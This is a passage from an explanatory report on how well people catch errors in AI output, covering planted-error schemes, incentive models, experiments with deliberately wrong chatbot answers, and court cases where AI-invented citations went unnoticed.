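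They compared planting with a second reader, so the result does not show that planting is worse than doing nothing. Raising the alarm more readily may also be worthwhile when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. After a false alarm, a hospital has to call a healthy woman back for tests, whereas someone reviewing an AI-written safety case only has to recheck a correct claim.

### Paying people to check a reliable AI

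People may also check less because they gain too little from checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, modelled this in 2025 and called the result the human-AI contracting paradox. In their model, as an AI system becomes more reliable, an employer has to pay more to make people check it properly, because a worker who approves everything without looking will nearly always be right.

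A simplified version shows the basic incentive. Suppose that checking one output costs a worker *c* in time and effort, that a check always finds an error if there is one, and that the output is wrong with probability *e*. The employer pays a bonus *B* for each error caught. The worker can expect to earn *eB* from a check, so checking is worthwhile only if *eB* is at least *c*:

*B* ≥ *c*/*e*

If a check costs $1, the bonus must be at least $10 when 10% of outputs are wrong, and at least $1,000 when 0.1% are.

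This version leaves out an important part of the problem. A $1,000 bonus paid once in a thousand outputs costs the employer an average of $1 per output, no more than the checking itself. The paradox is more serious when the employer pays for correct final outputs and cannot tell whether the worker checked them. A worker who does nothing then still gets paid 999 times in a thousand. To make a $1 check worthwhile, the employer would have to offer $1,000 for each correct output, and would owe it almost every time.

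In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general form of this result and treat Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and workers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*e*. Paying by spot checks doesn't help, since nearly all of the outputs in a random sample will be right whether or not anyone reviewed them. Under more complicated rules, such as a prize for high overall accuracy, the expected payment also grows without limit as *e* approaches zero, but its proven minimum grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*e*.

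In the model, planted errors solve this problem by showing the worker more errors without making the AI less accurate. If the employer replaces a share *s* of the outputs with wrong ones, the worker faces an error rate of *s* + (1 − *s*)*e*. The table shows the smallest bonus per caught error in the simplified version when a check costs $1.

| AI's own error rate | Without planting | With errors planted in 5% of outputs |
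|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | about $7 |
| 1% | $100 | about $17 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | about $20 |

In Yin and colleagues' scheme, workers earn a bonus only for finding planted errors, which the employer can verify because it already knows the right answer. Workers can't tell which errors are planted without checking the output, so looking for planted errors also catches real ones. With planting, the bonus never has to exceed $20, however good the AI becomes. However, the scheme works only as well as the planted errors are disguised, and preparing them also costs money.

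Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, lists other ways a rational employer might respond. The employer might delay adopting the better AI, accept occasional failures without any checking, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. Planting errors gives the employer some of the benefit of a less reliable system without the additional real mistakes.

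These models leave out the possibility that employees who care about their work will check carefully without a bonus. But the radiologists had every reason to find the cancers in the clinic and still missed 30%, so better incentives probably wouldn't have removed the whole effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports a visual search experiment in which larger rewards for rare targets made people better at finding them, but how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward. This is a reason to prefer planting to bonuses alone, since planting changes how often people come across errors.

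Bonuses can also have side effects. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses tailored to the situation improved the joint performance of people and an AI adviser, but people completed fewer tasks. The bonuses could also make people rely less on the AI where it was clearly better than they were.

### Estimating how many errors reviewers missed

An organisation can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors its reviewers missed. Suppose it plants 20 errors in a long AI-written report, and the reviewers find 12 of them, or 60%, along with 9 real errors. If they were equally good at finding real errors, those 9 would be 60% of the real total. The report would then contain 15 real errors (9 ÷ 0.6), and the reviewers would have missed 6 of them.

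The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are only half as easy to find, the 9 real errors the reviewers found were 30% of the total, so there were 30 and the reviewers missed 21.

| Ease of finding real errors, compared with planted ones | Share of real errors found | Estimated real errors | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 60% | 15 | 6 |
| Half | 30% | 30 | 21 |
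| A quarter | 15% | 60 | 51 |

The reviewers would find the same 12 planted errors and 9 real ones in all three cases, so the operator cannot tell from their results which case is the true one. If the report contains 500 claims, each with at most one real error, then 6, 21 or 51 of them could contain an undetected error, a rate of 1.2%, 4.2% or 10.2%.

Chance adds further uncertainty. Finding 12 of the 20 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Even if real and planted errors are equally easy to find, the 9 real errors found could be from a total of roughly 11 to 25. An operator could narrow this range by planting more errors, but that would not correct for planted errors that are too easy to find.

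Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make planted errors realistic. One is to alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce mistakes unlike the AI's own. The other is to reuse mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. These look natural, but because people caught all of them, they will probably include too few of the subtle errors that most worry the operator, and the estimated rate of missed errors will be too low.

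Evans and her co-authors partly avoided this problem. Some of their planted cases were mammograms that radiologists had originally read as clear, but on which the cancer was visible in hindsight, after a later scan had revealed it. For AI-written analysis, the nearest equivalent would be errors that passed review and came to light afterwards, for instance when a prediction failed or someone repeated the work. There are likely to be few such errors, and those from older systems may not resemble those from a newer one. The estimate would also be too low if training had made an AI's errors look right.

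Easy planted errors can still give an operator strong evidence that the checking is inadequate. If reviewers miss 40% of them, they are unlikely to do better on subtler errors. But a good score shows only that reviewers can catch errors of the kind planted.

### Planted errors in the review of AI output

In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies periodically plant errors in AI outputs, record whether reviewers catch them and share the results anonymously with the team. Coney also recommends auditing approved outputs to learn which errors people missed and why, and asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check. High confidence with low accuracy would indicate complacency. The advice comes without figures showing how well it works.

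Yin and colleagues tested their scheme in simulations, using survey data on American voters and data on proteins. They combined planted errors with a method for choosing which items people should label. This reduced the budget needed for an equally precise result by about 80% for the survey data and 70% for the proteins. But the simulated workers chose their effort by a formula, so the simulations did not test how real reviewers would behave. Real people might resent the planted errors, learn to recognise them or, like Becker's students, concentrate on errors of the same kind.

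Checking a long document costs far more than the $1 in the simplified model. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gives American Banker the example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends eleven hours verifying. If that person's time costs $50 an hour, a full check costs $550. With one faulty set of documents in a thousand, the bonus for finding it would have to be $550,000. Planting faults in one set out of twenty would reduce the bonus to about $11,000, which is still far too much for checking loan documents. An employer would do better to make checking cheaper, or to pay for the time and confirm that the person did the work.

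Planted errors are also dangerous if they stay in the document. In the mammogram study, the researchers kept the planted cases out of the hospital's official results. An organisation that plants errors in a report needs to record each one, so that it can remove those its reviewers miss before anyone relies on the report. It must also check that nobody has copied a false figure into another document or changed a conclusion to fit it.

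Airport software can instantly add a gun to an image of a bag, and inventing a reference takes little more work. Planting a faulty inference in a technical argument is much harder. The writer has to understand the argument well enough to be sure that the original step was sound, and to introduce an error that an expert could find but would not notice at a glance.

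## Experiments that gave people wrong AI answers

An experimenter who controls a chatbot's answers knows which are wrong and can count how many of the errors people catch. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three such experiments, in which 1,372 people solved short reasoning puzzles.

The two researchers, both at the Wharton School, were looking for *cognitive surrender*, their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. In *cognitive offloading*, by contrast, a person uses a tool for one step of the work, such as a calculator for a sum, but still directs the reasoning.

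### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

All participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known question of the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 worked without AI. The other 238 had the option of using a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It gave every answer confidently, with a short explanation. Because the researchers dictated the answers, it matters little that GPT-4o is now an old model.

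People consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the questions. They followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong.

The table shows how often people answered correctly in this experiment and in a later one that added rewards and feedback. The figures for people with AI include questions on which they did not use the chatbot.

| | No AI | AI had the right answer | AI had the wrong answer |
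|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

People were therefore about 14 percentage points less likely to be right when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. The harm was probably greater for those who consulted it. If people who ignored the chatbot did as well as the group without AI, those who consulted it and got a wrong answer were right only about 19% of the time, 27 points below the group without AI. The 19% figure may be too high, because people who ask for help may be worse at the puzzles to begin with.

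People followed about 80% of the wrong answers they read, but this figure overstates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of anyway. Participants without AI got 54% of the questions wrong, so people who read the wrong answers might have got 54% of those questions wrong without any advice.

This also makes it hard to tell who surrendered. Shaw and Nave count it as surrender whenever someone read a wrong answer and followed it, which happened in 73% of cases across all their experiments. In another 20%, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one, and in 7% they rejected it but made a different mistake. However, if someone thinks hard about the bat and the ball, settles on 10 cents and then sees the chatbot agree, that also counts as surrender, even though they reached the answer themselves. Moray and Inagaki raised the same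 objection to the simulator experiments.

Access to the chatbot also raised average accuracy, from 46% to 51%, even though half of its answers were wrong. At these rates, if people kept using it in the same way, it would have to be wrong about more than 64% of the questions to lower their accuracy. Few people would choose to use a chatbot that inaccurate. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people miss most of AI's errors, at least when those errors are tempting, but poor evidence that AI makes people's answers worse overall.

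People who said they trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

### Time limits, rewards and feedback

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, their accuracy fell from 47% to 33%. People followed wrong advice about as often with the time limit (72% of the time) as without it (75%). But when people under the time limit rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one less often. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on questions where it was wrong fell from 20% to 12%.

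In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told right after each question whether they had answered correctly. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they read, compared with 20% for people who got no rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92% compared with 88%. They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, whereas Chen and Howe's volunteers had mainly become more willing to report errors.

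Even so, people with rewards and feedback followed more than half of the wrong answers they read. They also did much better without AI, and a wrong answer lowered their accuracy by 19 points, from 64% to 46%, compared with 12 points for the other group. These estimates are rough because each person answered only one question without AI, but they give no sign that rewards and feedback reduced how much a wrong answer lowered accuracy.

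Shaw and Nave tested rewards and feedback only in combination, so their results don't show which of them helped. An employer can easily pay a bonus for accuracy, but someone reading an AI-written report rarely learns within seconds whether they were right to accept a claim. If most of the benefit came from feedback, an organisation would have to create it, for instance by planting errors and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

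### Confidence and "I don't know"

People with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers, averaging 77%, compared with 65% for people without it. Their confidence did not drop significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, the researchers asked about confidence after every question, and people were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

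People were still right more often when they felt surer. But a reviewer's confidence is a weak guide to whether the AI misled them, which limits the usefulness of Leigh Coney's suggestion that companies look for complacency by asking reviewers how sure they are.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), by Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and colleagues, reports another set of experiments, in which people could decline to answer. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. The researchers chose six questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. According to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the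 figures were 44% and 3%.

People working alone answered about 27% of the questions correctly, and those with access to AI about 9%. Average confidence rose from 30% to 76%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The fall in accuracy doesn't apply to normal use, because the researchers picked questions that the AI would fail. The disappearance of "I don't know" is more worrying for anyone who depends on human review. If reviewers wrongly feel sure of a claim instead of admitting that they couldn't verify it, the operator has no reason to check it again.

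Small penalties for wrong answers made people more cautious but did not remove the effect. People also became less willing to hold back when the AI gave advice they hadn't asked for, as many search engines and writing tools now do.

### Doctors and teachers

Puzzles and film trivia are a poor test of how professionals handle wrong AI answers, because professionals know their subject and have more at stake. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of them, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

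If the whole difference came from the three cases with faulty advice, the loss on those cases was about twice the average loss. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial cannot show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice. Some of the difference may come from help that one group did not get.

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced did so only about 46% of the time.

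The radiologists and physicians in these studies might have been equally misled by the same advice from a colleague. An experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece tested this by changing only the supposed source. Researchers showed all the teachers the same student work with a deliberately wrong grade, and told some that another teacher had given the grade and others that an AI system had. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, teachers corrected overly generous grades about equally often in both groups, but corrected overly harsh ones much less often when they thought the AI had given them.

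Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, thinks people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The AI label widened what the researchers call the grading fairness gap by 22%, but because this figure is relative, it does not show how many harsh grades went uncorrected. The result suggests that trust in AI depends on the kind of mistake it makes. Someone who tests reviewers with errors in only one direction could conclude that the AI label makes no difference, or that it matters a great deal.

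Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who called themselves confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. This is compatible with the mammogram study, in which the experienced radiologists had spent years reading scans. Knowing the subject seems to protect people somewhat, while being at ease with technology may make them more vulnerable. It might therefore be a mistake for organisations to choose their keenest AI users to check AI work, though the finding about teachers comes from one country and one task.

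### Making people answerable for checking

Many people who approve AI output are held accountable for meeting a deadline but not for checking the output. Le and Kunz (2026) argue in *When humans stop thinking* that this lack of accountability is the main reason people stop checking. They ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, 160 of whom worked in service jobs. When people had little accountability for monitoring the AI's output, they became more complacent and more often confirmed wrong output. Complex tasks and heavy workloads made this worse, as competing tasks did in the flight simulator.

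In the 1998 study, telling airline pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference, possibly because they had to answer for their performance as a whole and could reasonably spend their attention on flying. Le and Kunz looked at accountability for the checking itself. Someone accountable for verifying a reference list, for example, has to look up the references.

Holding people accountable for the results of their work also helped in one respect, by reducing commission errors among complacent people. One of the measures was how willing people were to oversee the AI, but people who say they are willing may still not do it when they are busy.

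Le and Kunz define complacency as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output. Parasuraman and Manzey's definition is broader and also covers lapses of attention. Accountability should work best against deliberate neglect, and will do less for a reader who carefully examines a wrong argument and finds it convincing.

### Mistaking agreement for confirmation

People may also overrate an AI's answer because it agrees with them. If a doctor and an AI read the same scan and both suspect a tumour, the doctor may treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence, even though it largely repeats the doctor's own. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

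*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much independence matters. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If one of them suspects the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both suspect it from separate evidence, the chance is 83%. But if the AI merely repeats the doctor's reading of the same scan, the chance remains 6.5%, and a doctor who thinks the evidence is separate will wrongly believe it is 83%.

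In a later paper, the same group built a model of how this affects accuracy and tested it with data. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, imagine someone answering a yes-or-no question. The person's own evidence has strength *H* and the AI's has strength *A*, both measured in log odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence can simply be added. A positive total means yes. Someone who ignores the overlap between the two judges by

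*H* + *βA*

where *β* is the person's trust in the AI, and equals 1 if they take its evidence at face value. Let *λ* be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the person and the AI are equally capable, the right weight for each is 1/(1 + *λ*). It falls from 1 when they share no evidence to one half when they share all of it. Someone who neglects the overlap keeps the weights the same and counts the shared evidence twice.

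A weak AI can then make such a person less accurate than they would be alone if *λ* is greater than 1 − *β*/2. If the person takes the AI at face value, this means an overlap of more than half. The double-counted evidence outweighs what only the person knows. Making the AI somewhat more capable can increase the harm, because it gives the person more evidence to count twice.

The loss of accuracy in this model is small, however. If a person who is right 76% of the time alone takes the AI at face value, their accuracy falls by at most about 1.3 percentage points. This worst case occurs when the AI has about a third of the person's evidence and no other evidence. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), a news account of the research, reported that a person and an AI together can do worse than either would alone. In the model, adding their evidence in this way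 can give a worse result than the better of the two would get alone, but never a worse result than the weaker one would. False confidence seems a bigger danger than lost accuracy, since the doctor in the example goes from 6.5% to 83% certain without learning anything new.

### People who trusted the AI too little

Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker first recorded an answer and a confidence level, then saw a response from one of two AI models and gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of first and final answers from 315 people.

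AI help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%. Workers did not treat the AI's evidence as fully independent of their own and gave it only about a quarter of the weight it warranted. At that level of trust, the AI could make someone less accurate only if more than about 86% of its evidence overlapped with theirs. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model. Treating overlapping evidence as independent, known as correlation neglect, is a plausible danger when a person and an AI work from the same material, but it did little or no harm in this experiment.

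GPT-4o alone was right 88% of the time, while people using it were right 85% of the time, so they must have rejected its right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. When their answer differed from GPT-4o's, they switched to its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that switched 92% of the time would have raised their accuracy by 2.6 points. If people keep rejecting the same share of an AI's advice as it improves, they will lose more by it, because more of the advice they reject will be right.

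Shaw and Nave's participants followed 80% of wrong answers, while the ChatBench workers gave the AI too little weight. Two differences between the experiments may explain this. Shaw and Nave's participants chose when to ask the AI, and people who ask for an answer probably want to use it. The ChatBench workers committed to their own answers first, then saw the AI's response whether they wanted it or not. Shaw and Nave also used wrong answers that people find tempting, while ChatBench used the AI models' natural mistakes. People's overall trust in an AI is a poor guide to how often they detect its errors, since someone can reject plenty of good advice and still accept most of the bad.

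A review of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants found that whether people prefer AI or humans also depends on the decision. According to MIT Sloan's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025), people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. If either condition is missing, they tend to avoid it. For example, patients often prefer a human doctor to an AI that is better at identifying skin cancer. These studies concern whom people want to rely on, so they don't show how well people would check an AI's answer.

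Other results on AI assistance are mixed. Amin and colleagues cite gains in medical imaging and in a large call centre, but also an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances. Any single figure for how much AI helps people depends on how good the AI was and how well people could do without it.

### Explanations and committing to an answer first

An AI's explanation of its reasoning helps people catch errors only if they check it. Amin and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that explanations do not appear to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase it. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its wrong answers, and people still followed four out of five of them.

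ChatBench suggests that seeing the AI's reasoning did help in one case. Kong and colleagues tried their simulated rule on the people who had used Llama, the weaker model. The rule used only each person's confidence and how often the AI got that question right, and it did 1.4 points worse than the people did. The researchers think people did better because they read the AI's response and judged its reasoning. This would be easier with a weak model, whose mistakes may be more obvious.

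Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept an AI's answer. One required people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's. Others made them wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing people an explanation did. However, people liked the most effective designs least, so they might well avoid them if given the choice. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

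Answering before reading the AI's answer makes errors easier to detect. If the two answers differ, the person knows that at least one is wrong and where to look. Someone who reads the AI's answer first may never form their own view to compare with it. Answering first helps less when the person's first thought is the same as the AI's mistake, as it often would be with the bat-and-ball problem.

Committing to an answer could also make people too attached to it. All of the ChatBench workers in the analysis answered before seeing the AI's answer, and they gave the AI too little weight. But the analysis has no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show whether answering first caused the distrust. Requiring people to answer first is probably most useful where accepting a wrong AI answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

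Another approach is to give advice only where people need it. Jann Spiess of Stanford and Bryce McLaughlin tested this in a simulated hiring task with 25 decisions, described in Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind*. People who received recommendations only in cases where a person was likely to be unsure or wrong decided more accurately than people who received a recommendation every time and people who received none. This approach requires knowing in advance where people go wrong, which is feasible for repeated decisions with known outcomes but much harder for a long argument on a new subject.

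### From one session to several weeks

Most of these experiments took place in a single session, so they don't show how people's checking changes over months of use. Shaw and Nave ask whether trust would grow or shrink with experience. Earlier research found that people often stop using an algorithm after they see it make a mistake. This would correct over-reliance to some extent, but only when users notice the mistakes.

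Nicolas Spatola found that relying on an AI that had given good answers made people worse at detecting obvious errors later. Constant reliability had a similar effect in the flight simulator. Dratsch and colleagues also gave the radiologists ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, which may have encouraged them to trust the system. An AI that performs well in a trial period could likewise make its users less alert to later errors.

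A four-week study at MIT tested whether practising with an AI helps people get better at spotting false news. The 67 participants judged news headlines and images, sometimes alone and sometimes with an assistant built on GPT-4o and Google search. The assistant made them 21% more likely to judge correctly, according to 24 Канал's *ChatGPT та Claude можуть послаблювати критичне мислення, виявило дослідження MIT*. But by the fourth week, they did 15.3% worse on new items without the AI than at the start. According to MIT Media Lab, they mainly got worse at identifying fake items and remained about as good at recognising real news.

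One would expect that pattern if people were losing the habit of looking for problems. But the study was small, and the participants may also have grown tired of the task after four weeks. The decline does fit the loss of skill among clinicians who had used AI support.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) offers related evidence from schoolwork on a larger scale. It reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. The effect varied with the students' age and with supervision. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had not caused a comparable loss, which the study explains by saying that they left the reasoning to the student. The result is relevant to Bainbridge's worry about lost skill, but the study did not measure whether students could catch an AI's mistakes.

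People may not realise that they are getting worse at spotting fakes. About a quarter of the participants in the MIT news study believed they were improving while their results were getting worse.

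## AI-written arguments in court and in the AI safety debate

Court records show in unusual detail how an AI's errors arose and who missed them, because judges have asked experts and lawyers how the errors got into documents they had signed. Nobody planned these errors, whereas in the experiments on wrong AI answers, researchers chose the errors and counted who caught them. In two of the court cases, the document was itself about AI.

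### An expert witness on misinformation

Minnesota prohibits spreading deepfakes (realistic AI-made videos or recordings) to injure a political candidate or influence an election. Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson challenged the law in 2024 on free-speech grounds. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, defended it with declarations, or sworn written statements, from two experts. One was Jeff Hancock, a communication professor who directs Stanford University's Social Media Lab.

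Hancock had asked GPT-4o to turn his bullet points into paragraphs. He had typed "cite" in brackets wherever he still had to add a reference, according to the law firm Dechert (2024). GPT-4o replaced these reminders with invented sources. One was a supposed 2023 study of how deepfake videos influence political attitudes, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge scolds state over AI errors in ‘deepfakes’ lawsuit* (2025). Nothing in the text then showed that Hancock had yet to look for the references.

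Hancock read the paragraphs and did not notice the errors. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion*, Judge Laura Provinzino pointed out that he normally checked the citations in his academic articles with reference software but had not done so for this declaration. Ellison's office also missed the errors and filed the declaration. The opposing side, Kohls and Franson, raised the problem when they asked the judge to exclude the evidence. After Ellison's office contacted him, Hancock admitted that two of his sources did not exist and that he had given the wrong authors for a third.

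Hancock stood by the points that the fake sources were meant to support. On 10 January 2025, Provinzino excluded his declaration and did not let Ellison file a corrected one. She accepted that the mistake was innocent and did not object to Hancock's use of AI, but wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output.

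### A citation that Claude reformatted

Music publishers including Concord and Universal sued Anthropic, which develops Claude, for copyright infringement in 2023. By spring 2025 the two sides were arguing over how large a sample of Claude's exchanges with users Anthropic should hand over. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, submitted a declaration on the sample size needed.

Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, had found a statistics article that supported a witness's testimony. Dukanovic (2025), a lawyer at the firm, explained in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* that she gave Claude a link to the article and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The article was "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke. The filed citation, reproduced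 in *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025) on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, gave the title as "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" and named two other people as authors.

The firm's staff opened the link, read the article and confirmed that it supported Chen's point. They corrected the volume and page numbers but did not notice that the title and authors were wrong. They also missed two smaller errors introduced into other citations while Claude was formatting them. Chen had read the article too. Hancock had failed to check whether his sources existed. Latham's team did the harder work of comparing the source with the claim, but missed the wrong title and authors, which a glance at the article's first page would have shown.

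Once again an opponent raised the error. Matthew Oppenheim, the publishers' lawyer, told the judge about it at the start of a hearing on 13 May 2025, according to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?*. Dukanovic complained that the publishers' side had not mentioned it when they first found it. An opponent has good reason to look for errors but may wait to reveal them until it would do the most damage.

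Judge Susan van Keulen struck out the paragraph and found that the error undermined the credibility of Chen's whole declaration, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic’s Olivia Chen’s declaration* (2025). She ordered a sample of 5 million, when the publishers had wanted 25 million and Anthropic 1 million.

The dispute over the title distracted from the better question of whether the article supported Chen's margin of error. Chen had proposed a relative margin of 25%, which for something that happens in 1% of exchanges means an estimate between 0.75% and 1.25%. The real article recommends a margin between 10% and 50%, which Dukanovic called entirely consistent with Chen's figure. Concord Music (2025) objected that the article gives only that range, not 25% specifically.

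Both statements are true, but the range is very wide. The required sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the relative margin of error. Compared with a 25% margin, a 10% margin needs a sample 6.25 times as large, and a 50% margin needs one a quarter as large. The article was real and supported Chen's figure, but it would have supported a much larger or much smaller sample equally well. Checking that the source exists would not reveal this.

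### What a count of court cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it contained 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill. That is an increase of about five cases a day.

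*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reported in November that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill counted 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

A fake citation enters the database only if somebody notices it, a court discusses it in a decision and Charlotin learns of that decision. With some exceptions, he leaves out cases where one side merely alleged that the other had used invented material. The database's total of 2,184 cases is consistent with about 240 missing filings if it includes nine in ten of those with such errors, or almost 20,000 if it includes only one in ten.

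The rise since 2023 may have happened because more lawyers are using AI or because their opponents have become better at looking for fakes, so it does not show that lawyers have become more careless. The second explanation would mean that courts miss fewer errors than before. Comparisons between groups have a similar problem. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of his British entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms, but warns that this does not establish which group makes more errors. Judges and opponents may look harder at one of them.

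To estimate how many errors courts miss, someone would have to check filings that nobody challenged. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yian Yin, 2026) did this for science by examining 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone, and found that preprint moderators and journal review had caught only a fraction of them.

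AI researchers are among those who have missed AI-generated errors. Cho Kyung-hyun, a prominent AI researcher at New York University, apologised after readers learned that a paper he had co-authored contained references invented by AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had already accepted the paper.

A similar audit of court filings looks feasible. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers software that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its records and flags those it cannot find. A person would still have to check each flagged citation, because the records may be incomplete. The audit would find only invented cases, not real ones that a brief misuses.

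### Why courts catch invented citations

In both cases about AI, the opposing side had a strong incentive to check. Clients pay lawyers to find weaknesses in the evidence against them, and discrediting an expert's declaration weakens that evidence. Checking whether a source exists takes only minutes. The European Court of Human Rights noted in *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), which announced a penalty for unverified AI citations, that a cursory search of its own case database would have revealed many of the errors.

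The database used to check citations has to be independent of the AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that Charlotin lists, two New York lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers defended them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

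Judges can also make these errors, and nobody is responsible for checking a ruling for them before it takes effect. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order by a federal court in Mississippi that a law clerk had drafted with an AI tool. The order cited a non-existent appeal decision and attributed statements to people who did not exist. Suspicions arose only after the court issued it. In October 2026 an appeals court set aside the injunction that followed and removed the judge from the case.

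Even a motivated opponent will not expose every kind of error. Hicks sorts AI's legal mistakes by what it takes to catch them. An AI may invent cases, misuse real ones, or cite a decision that a higher court has since overturned. Catching the last of these takes a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision.

Bad strategy is even harder to detect. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments made in earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice these mistakes. The opponent benefits from them and therefore has no reason to report them, so they will rarely appear in a database like Charlotin's.

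### Which of these conditions hold for arguments about AI risk

Arguments about AI risk have many critics, some with money or a reputation at stake. But nobody has to answer any particular argument, and critics will tend to choose the ones that are already well known. A company's internal analysis may have no hostile readers. Readers who already agree with an argument's conclusion have little reason to look for a weak step.

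Readers can look up the references in an AI-written argument about AI safety, as they can in a legal brief, but its central claims are usually harder to check. Suppose someone argues that safety training which works on today's systems will also work on much more capable ones. No database contains the answer, and two careful experts may still disagree after years of discussion. No judge has to rule on the question or can penalise a writer for getting it wrong, so a bad argument can keep circulating even after someone has refuted it.

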